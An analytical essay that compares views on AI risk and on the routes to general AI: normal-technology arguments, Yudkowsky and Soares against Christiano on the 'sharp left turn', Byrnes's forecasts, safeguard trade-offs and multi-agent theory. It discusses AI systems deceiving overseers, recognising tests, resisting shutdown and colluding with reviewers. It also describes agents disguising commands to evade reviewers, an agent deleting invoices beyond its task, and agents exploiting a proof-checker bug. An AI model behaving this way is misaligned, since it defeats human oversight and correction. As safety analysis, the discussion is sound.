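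Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on how technologies spread. According to the law journal Jotwell, they distinguish invention (a new language model), innovation (a legal research tool built on it) and diffusion (law firms adopting it). Each stage has its own delays, and they think that use in safety-critical work trails the technology by decades. Even a sudden improvement in models would therefore reach hospitals slowly, leaving time to find and fix problems.

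From this point of view, the agent that deleted the invoices had more access than its job required, which is a familiar fault. Security engineers already know to remedy it by granting only the access needed, auditing what happens, and building in a safe way to fail. Product law already deals with companies that sell defective goods. Kapoor and Narayanan have also helped develop a way to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. The distinction matters to a buyer because an agent that gets nine jobs in ten right might always fail at the same kind of job, or might fail unpredictably. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) connects this way of measuring reliability to Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as normal technology.

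In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately do not plan for much more advanced AI. They see no need to, because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability, and they expect to be better able to prepare once the world they describe has arrived. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, want to build infrastructure early because it may be hard to change later.

Preparing for the wrong future could also do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan criticise policies that restrict people before anyone has shown harm, burden those who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They focus on nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. Those treaties are partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly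 available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To delay the spread of capabilities any longer than that, a government would have to license models, restrict open ones and keep tightening the rules.

They cite the 1990s as a warning, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Online banking and shopping later came to depend on encryption.

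Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and fixed weaknesses faster. For biological attacks, companies could screen orders for synthetic genetic material more carefully, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Resilience is attractive partly because it doesn't require an accurate forecast. A hospital with good backups is better off whether the intruder is a teenager, a criminal using an agent, or an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

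The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks it isn't, because its capabilities can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this justifies stronger government action. They reply that automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws for years, and became a core part of defence because defenders could use them too. They acknowledge that the change was painful, since for a while a 15-year-old could bring down the largest shopping sites.

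Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI, so they rely on resilience to deal with misuse. Slow diffusion also doesn't protect people from a developer's own agents. The 2026 incidents began inside AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

Their argument is strongest against policies that help only if a particular forecast comes true, and much weaker against activity logs and incident reports, which are useful now. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, so they could accept much of what Chan and colleagues propose without sharing the reasons for it.

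### When the system understands more than its overseers

Yudkowsky's essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, both from 2022, argue that people could become very good at supervising weak systems and still lose control of the first one able to overpower them. They are concerned with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Their argument needs four premises:

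1. Developers can learn from failures only while a system is too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. A system strong enough to cause one will have options that weaker systems lacked, so its good behaviour must carry over to conditions that nobody could safely test.
3. Skills carry over to new conditions better than good behaviour does.
4. Some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving overseers, first appears when a system is capable enough to succeed at it.

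The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Soares reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because a false belief leads to failure in all of them, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes in training and differs from them elsewhere. Soares compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants and so produced people with a taste for food and sex. When people became intelligent enough to understand the process, they invented contraception rather than making descendants their main aim.

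Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in video games to let certain characters remove it from the game. It learns to do so, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Later the system becomes able to master subjects such as physics and psychology. Its skills carry over, but it stops being willing to be switched off, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve much. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and expects scores on alignment tests to improve before it happens, giving people a false sense of security.

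The fourth premise is easier to see with an ordinary agent. An agent might leave the invoices alone because it has learned to respect the limit, or because it expects someone to read the trace. As long as someone reads it, the record is the same in either case. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the better it is at recognising tests, the weaker a good result is as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

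Yudkowsky estimates that roughly half the problems of highly capable AI would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their overseers. This assumes that deception is a typical alignment problem, meaning that half the problems appear before it and half after. As Yudkowsky says, that assumption is a guess, and the estimate could be far off in either direction.

Even an honest system could be impossible to supervise by reading its plans. Yudkowsky suggests that a person in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't work out that it would produce cold air, because it relies on physics they didn't know. An overseer could likewise understand every step of a plan and miss its result. He argues that if people can foresee everything an AI system's plan in some field will do, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

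Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened this position. They restated it in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Whether oversight can keep up

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts much of the argument, including that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps abruptly. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it. The two disagree mainly about what people can learn beforehand.

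Christiano agrees that people have to succeed on the first attempt that could be fatal, but says Yudkowsky often treats this as if they could learn nothing from earlier failures. Researchers can study deception in systems that are still bad at it. Christiano adds that the problems deception might hide don't make the overall odds much worse, because failing to prevent deception is fatal by itself, and preventing it would let people see the remaining problems and work on them.

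Christiano also doubts that developers will face one great leap in capability, because they can keep training systems as capability gradually rises. Suppose, for illustration, that overseers can reliably check a system up to 20% more capable than they are. If each new system is 10% more capable than the last, and overseers can use it to help them once it has passed their checks, oversight can keep up with capability. Oversight would fail if capability jumped 50% at once, or if a system passed the checks by deceiving the overseers. Yudkowsky expects both to happen, while Christiano thinks such a jump is unlikely and that deception can be studied in advance.

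The 20% margin assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, which Christiano says is true in almost every field of research and development. Formal proofs are the clearest case, since a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. But checking is easier only for someone who knows what to check, and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a reason for caution about work other than proofs. Programmers in the experiment often missed silent defects in code and felt confident anyway.

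AI reviewers might supply that knowledge, but only if they don't side with the system they are reviewing. Yudkowsky warns that two sufficiently advanced systems could agree that the reviewer will let a harmful plan through in exchange for a share of the gains. He excludes systems of roughly human intelligence from this particular scenario. Christiano replies that developers needn't rely on the reviewer's goodwill, because they can train it to find compelling objections to other systems' proposals. I find this persuasive as long as someone can tell valid objections from those that only seem convincing, which still requires competent overseers.

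Christiano also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. Humans carefully bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though he thinks the breeding might fail at abilities far beyond that range.

Progress since 2022 hasn't settled the argument, because both sides expected AI to become more useful before it became able to overpower people. Neither side has measured how large a jump in capability overseers could manage. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different things about how much the AI does on its own and how much people supervise it. If so, the answer depends partly on how companies use AI, and those that let agents run for weeks without supervision would be creating the conditions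 under which Soares's argument is most plausible.

### If general AI has another design

Byrnes is closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano, but for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain.

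Byrnes guesses that developers could train a human-level system of this kind on something like a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build one. If he is right, most plans for governing AI would be upset. Knowing where every giant data centre is would help governments only slightly, because the dangerous system might be running in somebody's office.

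It might also arrive with little warning. Once the new design does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of research, compared with the millions in *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models. That research might take two years, or almost no time. Byrnes doesn't expect developers to release the system before then, or even to use it much themselves, because improving it would be a better use of their time.

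Rules that apply only once a company sells or deploys a system would then take effect too late. Customers would have reported no incidents, and insurers would have no records to study. An organisation that wanted to grant autonomy based on the system's track record would have none to judge. Even for ordinary agents, building a convincing record could take more than a year. Practices for containing models during training, such as those NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, would be more relevant, but they would help only if a small research group had heard of them and chose to follow them.

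Testing would also be harder if the system kept learning. It might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a month later, so a certificate based on that test would be out of date. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to develop alignment methods and secure testing procedures while the new design still looks irrelevant. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safer alternative.

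All the numbers are guesses, as Byrnes says, and the argument for rapid arrival has a gap, because a simple idea can still need a lot of development. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet reaching their present level took many years of research. Researchers might also combine the new design with language models, which would make progress more gradual. The new design could then first appear in products whose harnesses already have access limits and monitors.

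Byrnes argues that an important idea can remain undiscovered for a long time despite great rewards for finding it. He compares the undiscovered design to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote. He expects language models to serve only as everyday research tools in the search for the design. If they can contribute more than that, the companies with the best models might find the design first.

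*Retiring “AGI”*, an essay in the newsletter *Synthetic Minds*, proposes replacing the term "AGI" with two paths and governing them separately. On the first path, economic automation, language models do work using tools and permissions that people give them. The main dangers are misuse, overreliance, badly set permissions and the concentration of power in a few companies. On the second path, AI systems with a new design learn continually, have a lasting sense of themselves and pursue their own goals. These systems would raise questions about alignment and possibly about their own rights. The essay predicts that the first of them will appear by the mid-2030s.

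Its author disagrees with Byrnes about the main danger on the second path. Byrnes fears that such a system would not care whether people survive. The author dismisses the idea that an urge to destroy humanity would arise spontaneously, and worries more that people would force these systems to work, giving them a reason to see humans as a threat. People who agree that general AI will have a new design can therefore still disagree about which rules it needs.

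Separate rules would also need a test for telling the paths apart. The harness already lets agents keep notes between sessions, and a developer might later add a way for the model itself to learn from each job. It would be better to test whether the system can acquire lasting abilities or goals after its last safety review than to rely on what the company calls its product, since the company could keep calling it automation. Any system that can acquire them would need further reviews, whatever its design.

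### What each safeguard assumes

The claim that today's methods won't work is too broad to test, because different methods rely on different things. In the table, greater capability means the agent is better at planning, finding weaknesses and understanding people. Greater speed means only that it acts faster. A new design means a system that learns continually and isn't mainly a language model.

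| Safeguard | What it assumes | Would greater capability break it? | Would greater speed break it? | Would a new design break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | A person can foresee what the action will do and has time to think about it | Yes, once people can't foresee the effects | Yes, unless the agent waits and asks rarely | Not if it still acts in steps that software can pause |
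| Automated reviewers | The reviewer recognises harm and the agent can't fool it | Yes, if agents improve faster than reviewers | Mostly no, because the reviewer is fast too | Perhaps, until developers train and test reviewers on the new system |
| Access limits | The barrier has no gap, and permitted actions can't add up to serious harm | Partly, because the agent may find gaps or persuade people to open them | No, if the limits apply automatically | Not where they are enforced, but small developers may not use them |
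| Records | The record is complete, and someone can understand it in time | Partly, because the agent may hide its aims or alter the record | Partly, because people fall behind, though software can search | Partly, because actions remain visible but what it has learned may not |
| Incident reporting | People notice failures and survive them, and the lessons apply to the next system | Yes, if the first serious failure is hidden or irreversible | Yes, if harm spreads faster than warnings | Partly, because reporting channels survive but some lessons don't |
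| Liability | Courts can trace the harm to someone who can pay and who took that risk into account | Yes, for harm too large for anyone to pay for | Partly, because losses can grow before anyone steps in | Partly, if many small groups can build it |

Approval prompts seem to be the weakest safeguard, and they can fail even when the agent isn't superintelligent. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, even though they could have read and understood them. This supports the argument for ordinary security more than the argument from superior intelligence, since a locked folder would have stopped some of those commands.

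Automated reviewers cope much better with agents' speed, but there is less evidence that they can cope with more capable agents. In Anthropic's experiment, no agent wrote the commands with the aim of getting past the reviewer. A capable agent with that aim might disguise a harmful command or split it into parts that look harmless. To test Christiano's hope that oversight can keep up, researchers would have to let agents try to defeat the reviewer, work on both, and see which improves faster.

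Access limits hold up best against fast agents, because a blocked action stays blocked however often an agent tries it. But a more capable agent would notice more gaps like the one that led to the invoices, and one that understood people well might ask a tired administrator for permission. Byrnes's scenario raises a different problem, because the limits could work perfectly inside large companies and have no effect on a dangerous system in someone else's office.

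Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but it weakens when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Liability therefore gives it a financial reason to account for only a hundredth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but no insurer could cover damage on the scale that Yudkowsky fears, which would leave nobody alive to bring a claim.

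The usefulness of incident reporting depends on how many chances people get to learn from accidents. If AI causes harm as ordinary technology does, each report helps prevent later accidents. If Yudkowsky is right, reports help only until there is a system that can cause an irreversible catastrophe. Byrnes would add that the best reports about language models may be of little use for a system that learns differently. Even then, knowing whom to call would give officials some advantage.

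### What would tell the arguments apart

The case for treating agents as ordinary technology depends on where serious harm comes from and whether defenders can keep up. It would be stronger if schools and hospitals that received AI security tools suffered fewer successful attacks over the next few years, and if most serious accidents had familiar causes, such as excessive permissions. It would be weaker if well-equipped defenders kept falling behind, or if serious harm kept coming from agents inside AI companies that followed normal security practice. Slow adoption by law firms would be weak evidence either way, because the critics' worst scenarios don't depend on law firms adopting AI.

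The dispute between Christiano and Soares is harder to test because both can explain good results from today's models. The way failures arrive would be better evidence, since Christiano expects weaker systems to show recognisable versions of a problem before stronger ones make it dangerous, while Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capability to break several protections at about the same time. Developers could train a model not to deceive its overseers, then train it on harder work without repeating that earlier training, and check at each stage whether it still avoids deceiving them. They would need tests that the model can't easily recognise, or a good result wouldn't settle the question.

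Soares has said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify those levels, but hoped to recognise them when AI reached them. Better answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he already expects models to improve at those.

Byrnes gives a clearer example of something he predicts language models will never do, which is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human intervention. An agent that did this would be strong evidence against his prediction. It would also support Narayanan and Kapoor if ordinary audits and access limits had kept the agent under control throughout, though Soares could reply that the dangerous leap was still to come. If a small team instead matched the leading models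 with a few graphics cards and a system that kept learning, Byrnes's warning would become urgent. Governments that monitor data centres to find out where advanced AI is being built would then need another method.

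## The view that present agent designs lead to general AI

Byrnes's prediction is about language models, but an agent also has tools, saved notes and sometimes other agents to call on. People who think agents lead to general AI may expect any of four things:

- a better language model becomes general in much the same harness;
- a developer combines specialised agents into a system that is general, though none of its parts is;
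- agents with many different owners trade and cooperate until the network as a whole can do almost anything a person can;
- agents do AI research and help people build a different kind of system, which is the general one.

Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for or against the others. A model that passed Legg's test would not show that a market of agents can become intelligent. Byrnes could accept the research route, since it allows general AI to have a new design.

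### A stronger model in much the same harness

A bare language model has limits that have little to do with how well it reasons. It can't look up recent news, it makes mistakes in long calculations, it loses whatever no longer fits in its context window, and it can't run its own code to test it. A harness can supply a search engine, a calculator, a place to keep notes and a machine to run the code on. Genewein and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao, Schick, Yao and others on models that pass parts of a problem to outside tools, such as a program that runs code. Today's coding agents still work this way.

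Training has since changed too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes how developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach reasoning to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek-R1. The models began to backtrack and check their own work. Training on long tasks, such as writing a program, extends this method. If the reward depends on the finished program, the model has to learn what to do when a test fails at the fortieth step.

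Better memory can also reveal ability that a model already has, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness had been discarding the model's reasoning, so its score there could have wrongly suggested that it couldn't work out unfamiliar rules. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a theoretical ranking of agent systems by the kinds of computation their structure allows. Some structures can't carry out certain computations if each response has a fixed maximum length. Others match a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but a system with such a structure still has to find the right program.

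Genewein and colleagues base a theoretical argument on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does best on average across all computable tasks. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but its method is simply to predict what will happen and use the predictions to plan. Training on text teaches a model to predict, and a harness can add planning. The researchers think this lends some support to the idea that present methods could go a long way, but they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive.

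Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods, including tools and retrieval, are not enough for human-level AGI. Models still need better memory, continual learning and more reliable decisions in changing situations. They nevertheless regard these improvements as evolutions of the present approach, because many researchers are already trying to add them to current models. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as a present design. If a future agent updated its model after every job, Genewein and colleagues could call it an evolution, while *Retiring "AGI"* would put it on a separate path with its own rules.

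Recent progress favours this view. In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued that initial training, reinforcement learning, extra computation while answering, and better harnesses would all keep producing gains through 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four have kept working so far.

It is harder to say how far the gains will go. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. At that rate, developers would have a thousand times as much effective compute after three years. But if each equal step in ability needs ten times the compute of the one before, that increase yields only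 three steps.

### A team of specialists

A developer could also divide the work among specialised agents. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems are a necessary step towards AGI and that enlarging a single model is not enough. Their mathematical argument begins with an assumption about tasks.

They assume that every job belongs to one of *K* kinds. Describing a job takes *D* numbers, but jobs of one kind vary in only a few of them, at most *d*. Each kind has its own rule connecting a job to the right answer, and a learner needs different settings for each kind.

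Suppose a company has two kinds of job, checking invoices and answering complaints. An invoice has an amount and a date, and a complaint has a length and a degree of anger. Four numbers can describe any job, and for each job two of them are zero, so *K* is 2, *D* is 4 and *d* is 2.

Liao and colleagues first compare the best settings for a single learner and for specialists. For example, a learner might have one setting, from 0 to 10, for how freely it interprets what it reads. The best setting is 0 for invoices and 10 for complaints, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the best setting. If the two kinds of job are equally common, a single learner does best at 5 and has a penalty of 25 on every job. Two specialists, each with its own setting, have none. Liao and colleagues call the single learner's compromise the "Average Trap".

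They then compare how much each system has to learn from. With *N* examples, they take the single learner's error to shrink in proportion to *N*^(−1/*D*). A router, which is a program that sends each job to a specialist, lets each specialist learn from its own *N*/*K* examples, with an error proportional to (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*). They add up the specialists' errors and at first assume that the router makes no mistakes. Leaving out constants, the company would need these numbers of examples:

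| Target error | One learner | Router with two specialists |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 80,000 |

The single learner needs 12.5 times as many examples for the looser target and 1,250 times as many for the stricter one. By the same reasoning, Liao and colleagues conclude that specialists also need fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They describe the advantage as exponential, and it does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by their formulas it grows only as a power law with the number of examples. In the company's case, ten thousand times as many examples would make the specialists' advantage ten times larger.

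Liao and colleagues then allow for a router that makes mistakes. The resulting loss is the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the harm from that choice. For a neural network router, their upper limit on the error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists, so four times as many specialists would double the limit unless the router had more training examples. A router built from decision trees works better with large numbers of specialists, but may perform poorly when the boundaries between jobs are complicated.

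They conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because too few can't specialise enough and too many make it hard for the router to choose correctly. Their formula doesn't establish this by itself, because the term that is supposed to fall as specialists are added rises unless dividing the work further also makes each part simpler. The best number therefore depends on how the tasks divide.

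### From a router to a graph of agents

Many jobs need several agents to work in turn. If a customer complains that an invoice is wrong, for example, one agent has to find the correct total before another can write the reply. Liao and colleagues represent such a system as a directed graph, in which arrows show which agent passes work to which and no path leads back to its start.

Each agent in the graph has a weight that measures how much a small error in its output would change the final result, across every path from that agent to the result. Liao and colleagues call the sum of these weights *C*(*G*), and the whole system's error is roughly *C*(*G*) × (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*). Their main theorem is that this error falls faster than a single model's as data or parameters increase, provided *C*(*G*) is finite.

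Liao and colleagues use the weights to make a sensible recommendation, which is to put checks after long chains and before critical decisions. If the invoice agent overstates a total by $100 and the other agent copies it, the whole error reaches the customer. If a check against the original order reduces the error to $10, only a tenth of it gets through.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems. In a graph with a finite number of agents and no loops, *C*(*G*) is finite as long as no agent magnifies an error without limit. But it could still be so large that, with any realistic amount of data, the specialists would do worse than a single model. Critics doubt present designs partly because errors compound over long chains.

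### How far the specialists' advantage extends

The mathematics favors the specialists because it assumes they know in advance which two numbers matter for their jobs, while the single learner has to prepare for every combination of four, including angry complaints with an amount and a date, which never occur. But a very simple single learner could answer each job by copying the answer to the most similar job it has seen. An invoice will usually resemble another invoice more than a complaint, so the learner's past invoices need to cover only two dimensions. Its error would shrink at about the specialists' rate without any router.

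The Average Trap has a similar weakness. A learner with one setting must compromise, but a large neural network can treat an invoice differently from a complaint. Liao and colleagues reply that tasks can still conflict during the training of a large network. That is true, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining penalty is. They also cite the success of mixture-of-experts models, in which a single model sends each input to different parts of its own network, as support for specialisation. But that success also suggests that developers can get some of the benefits of specialisation without separate agents.

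Tasks also overlap. The complaint about an invoice belongs to both kinds, and general AI would have to handle many such mixtures. Liao and colleagues reduce the single learner's penalty in proportion to the overlap, so if half of what matters is common to all tasks, the penalty halves. Specialists keep some advantage unless the overlap is complete. But Liao and colleagues assume plenty of examples of every kind of task. When examples are scarce, a single model may gain from overlap, because what it has learned from thousands of invoices can help it with the first complaint about one.

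Routing is least reliable when a job is new, because the router can only choose among the specialists it has, and it might have none that are suitable. This matters under Legg's definition, because his testers would look for such jobs. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that current multi-agent systems often fail, and blame poorly designed graphs. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to test if every failure counts as evidence of bad design.

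Today's teams of agents provide little evidence for the theory because their specialisation is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues point out that the "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their calculation that each specialist learns its own task separately.

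Even if a team of specialist models clearly beat a single model, that wouldn't show that general AI is within reach. A team could make a tenth as many mistakes as one model and still be unable to learn a new job over several months. The theorem concerns errors on a fixed set of tasks as the number of examples keeps growing, while a general system would also have to handle tasks outside that set. Liao and colleagues give a reason to use specialists when a developer knows how the work divides, which is useful for building agents but falls well short of showing that they lead to AGI.

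### Agents with many owners

General ability might also emerge from a group of agents without anyone designing the whole system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI". Each agent would fall short of general AI, but the agents would have complementary skills and could find, hire and instruct each other as needed.

Their example is a financial report produced by several agents. One agent takes the request and has a second find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth analyses the trends with code, and the first writes the summary. A good general-purpose agent with the right tools can now attempt all of these steps alone, so the example shows how agents could combine their skills, but it doesn't show an ability that only a group could have.

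Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument. A company that only wants its invoices read has no reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheap one reads them just as well. Such demand would support many specialised agents and make programs for choosing among them more valuable. Shared protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other would make the agents easier to combine. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to appear.

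People could also belong to the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as repairing a machine. But if people set the goals and did whatever the agents couldn't, the general ability would come largely from the people.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better routing or clearer communication can cause a group of agents to start working in coordination, even though no individual agent changes. Tests of individual agents could miss this shift. The model also suggests that crude agents can sustain a simple division between a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of a real network.

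Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on their hypothesis and proposes that the systems governing networks of agents include ways to detect early general ability. Legg's test would be difficult to apply to such networks because it requires full access to a system's internals, which would belong to many companies.

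The comparison with human organisations makes patchwork AGI seem more natural than it may be. A research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone, but its members are already generally intelligent and can learn what they need when a project changes. In discussing collectives, Genewein and colleagues also start with agents already at AGI level and consider how they might form something more capable. Their discussion therefore doesn't show that weaker agents would become general together.

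Agents with different owners may also have less varied skills than the number of owners suggests, since many run on the same few models. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much similar language models gain from working together. If every agent lacks the same ability, adding more agents helps only if some new combination of them makes up for the lack. The hypothesis is a good reason to test groups as well as individual agents, but nobody has shown that a network of present agents is becoming general.

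### Agents that help build something else

Agents could lead to general AI without becoming general themselves. Suppose one is very good at writing and testing training code but can't learn a receptionist's job from experience. It might still help researchers discover a method of continual learning, which they would then build into a new system.

Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that neural networks trained as they are today will never reach AGI, even with tools and a harness. They suggest that AI systems short of AGI could help researchers find what comes next. The research route is therefore less demanding than the others, because the agents need to be good at only one kind of work and people can supply the abilities they lack.

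Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve its successors. Agents can write better code and produce better designs, including chip designs. They can produce data, such as records of solved problems, that developers use to train the next model. They can also divide research among themselves and use the effort they save to do more of it. Some of this already happens, though people disagree about how much it speeds up AI research. If the result is another language model in a similar harness, the research route is a form of the stronger-model route.

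The number of artificial researchers could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough computers could increase its number of artificial researchers 20-fold within hours or weeks by running more copies.

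Waiting for experiments would limit how much agents could speed up research. A ten-year project might involve six years of thinking and writing code and four years of waiting for experiments. If agents did the thinking and coding ten times faster, that part would take 0.6 years and the whole project 4.6. Even infinitely fast agents would need at least four years unless they ran fewer or shorter experiments. More capable agents might do that by choosing better hypotheses.

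Agents also need a reliable way to tell whether a result is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Mathematics is among the easier fields to check, and it would be harder to notice that agents had exploited a flaw in a test of general intelligence, especially if they were improving a system whose design nobody fully understood.

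Someone who doubts language models may therefore find the research route the most plausible of the four, but it leaves open how long the work would take and what the successor would be like.

### What Legg and Hassabis expect

Some people who have worked on AGI for many years expect it soon. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is the lower of his two thresholds, set at what people can typically do.

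Hassabis uses a more demanding definition of AGI: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he had estimated three to five years. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) adds that he expects AGI to differ from current models by reasoning consistently and offering original ideas.

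These forecasts show what two well-informed people believe, but they don't explain how present designs would lead to general AI. Legg co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, which describes today's methods as widely considered insufficient, so he may expect researchers to add the missing parts soon. Hassabis doesn't assume that present designs are enough either. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz quotes him as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May he called agents a "practice run" for AGI, but that doesn't imply that agents will turn into it.

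According to 澎湃新闻, one reason for his shorter estimate is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. Its software is specialised for biology and predicts how molecules fit together, so its success is weak evidence that a language model with tools will become general.

Both men also have a professional stake in the subject. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist in August, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), and Alphabet sells AI. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to dismiss the forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same proportion, AGI would take between two and nine years. Nobody knows whether the pattern in short-term forecasts also holds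 for forecasts about AGI.

Definitions account for some of the disagreement about dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the *State of AI Report*'s prediction of AGI in 2027, which doesn't define AGI, with a survey of experts and experienced forecasters that defines it. The survey required AI to outperform experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, and the median answer was 2050. A system could meet Legg's standard decades before it met the survey's, so forecasts with very different dates could all be right.

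## The view that general AI needs something present agents lack

Many people who expect general AI to take longer think that present agents lack a particular ability. They usually point to lasting learning from experience, an internal model of how the world works, reliability over long tasks, or original thought. If developers could add the missing ability to a language model in a harness, today's agents might still lead to general AI, even if sceptics are right about what they lack now.

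### Learning on the job

During training, developers set a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and in most products these stay fixed until the next version. If a user corrects an agent, it can do better for the rest of the session, but the next session starts with the same weights and whatever notes the harness saved. Correcting an employee has a more lasting effect because practice changes the employee herself, often in ways nobody could write down.

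Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short exchanges. For example, a health agent could follow someone's sleep, activity and diet for months and adapt its advice. Its reward would come from measured results, such as resting heart rate. Developers often reward a model when experts approve of its answer, before anyone knows the consequences, so the model can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. A heart rate doesn't depend on expert opinion, but an agent might improve it without improving the person's health. Silver and Sutton would therefore let the user's feedback adjust which measurements count.

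They think today's technology is a good enough foundation for this, given the right algorithms. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is an approximation it must keep correcting.

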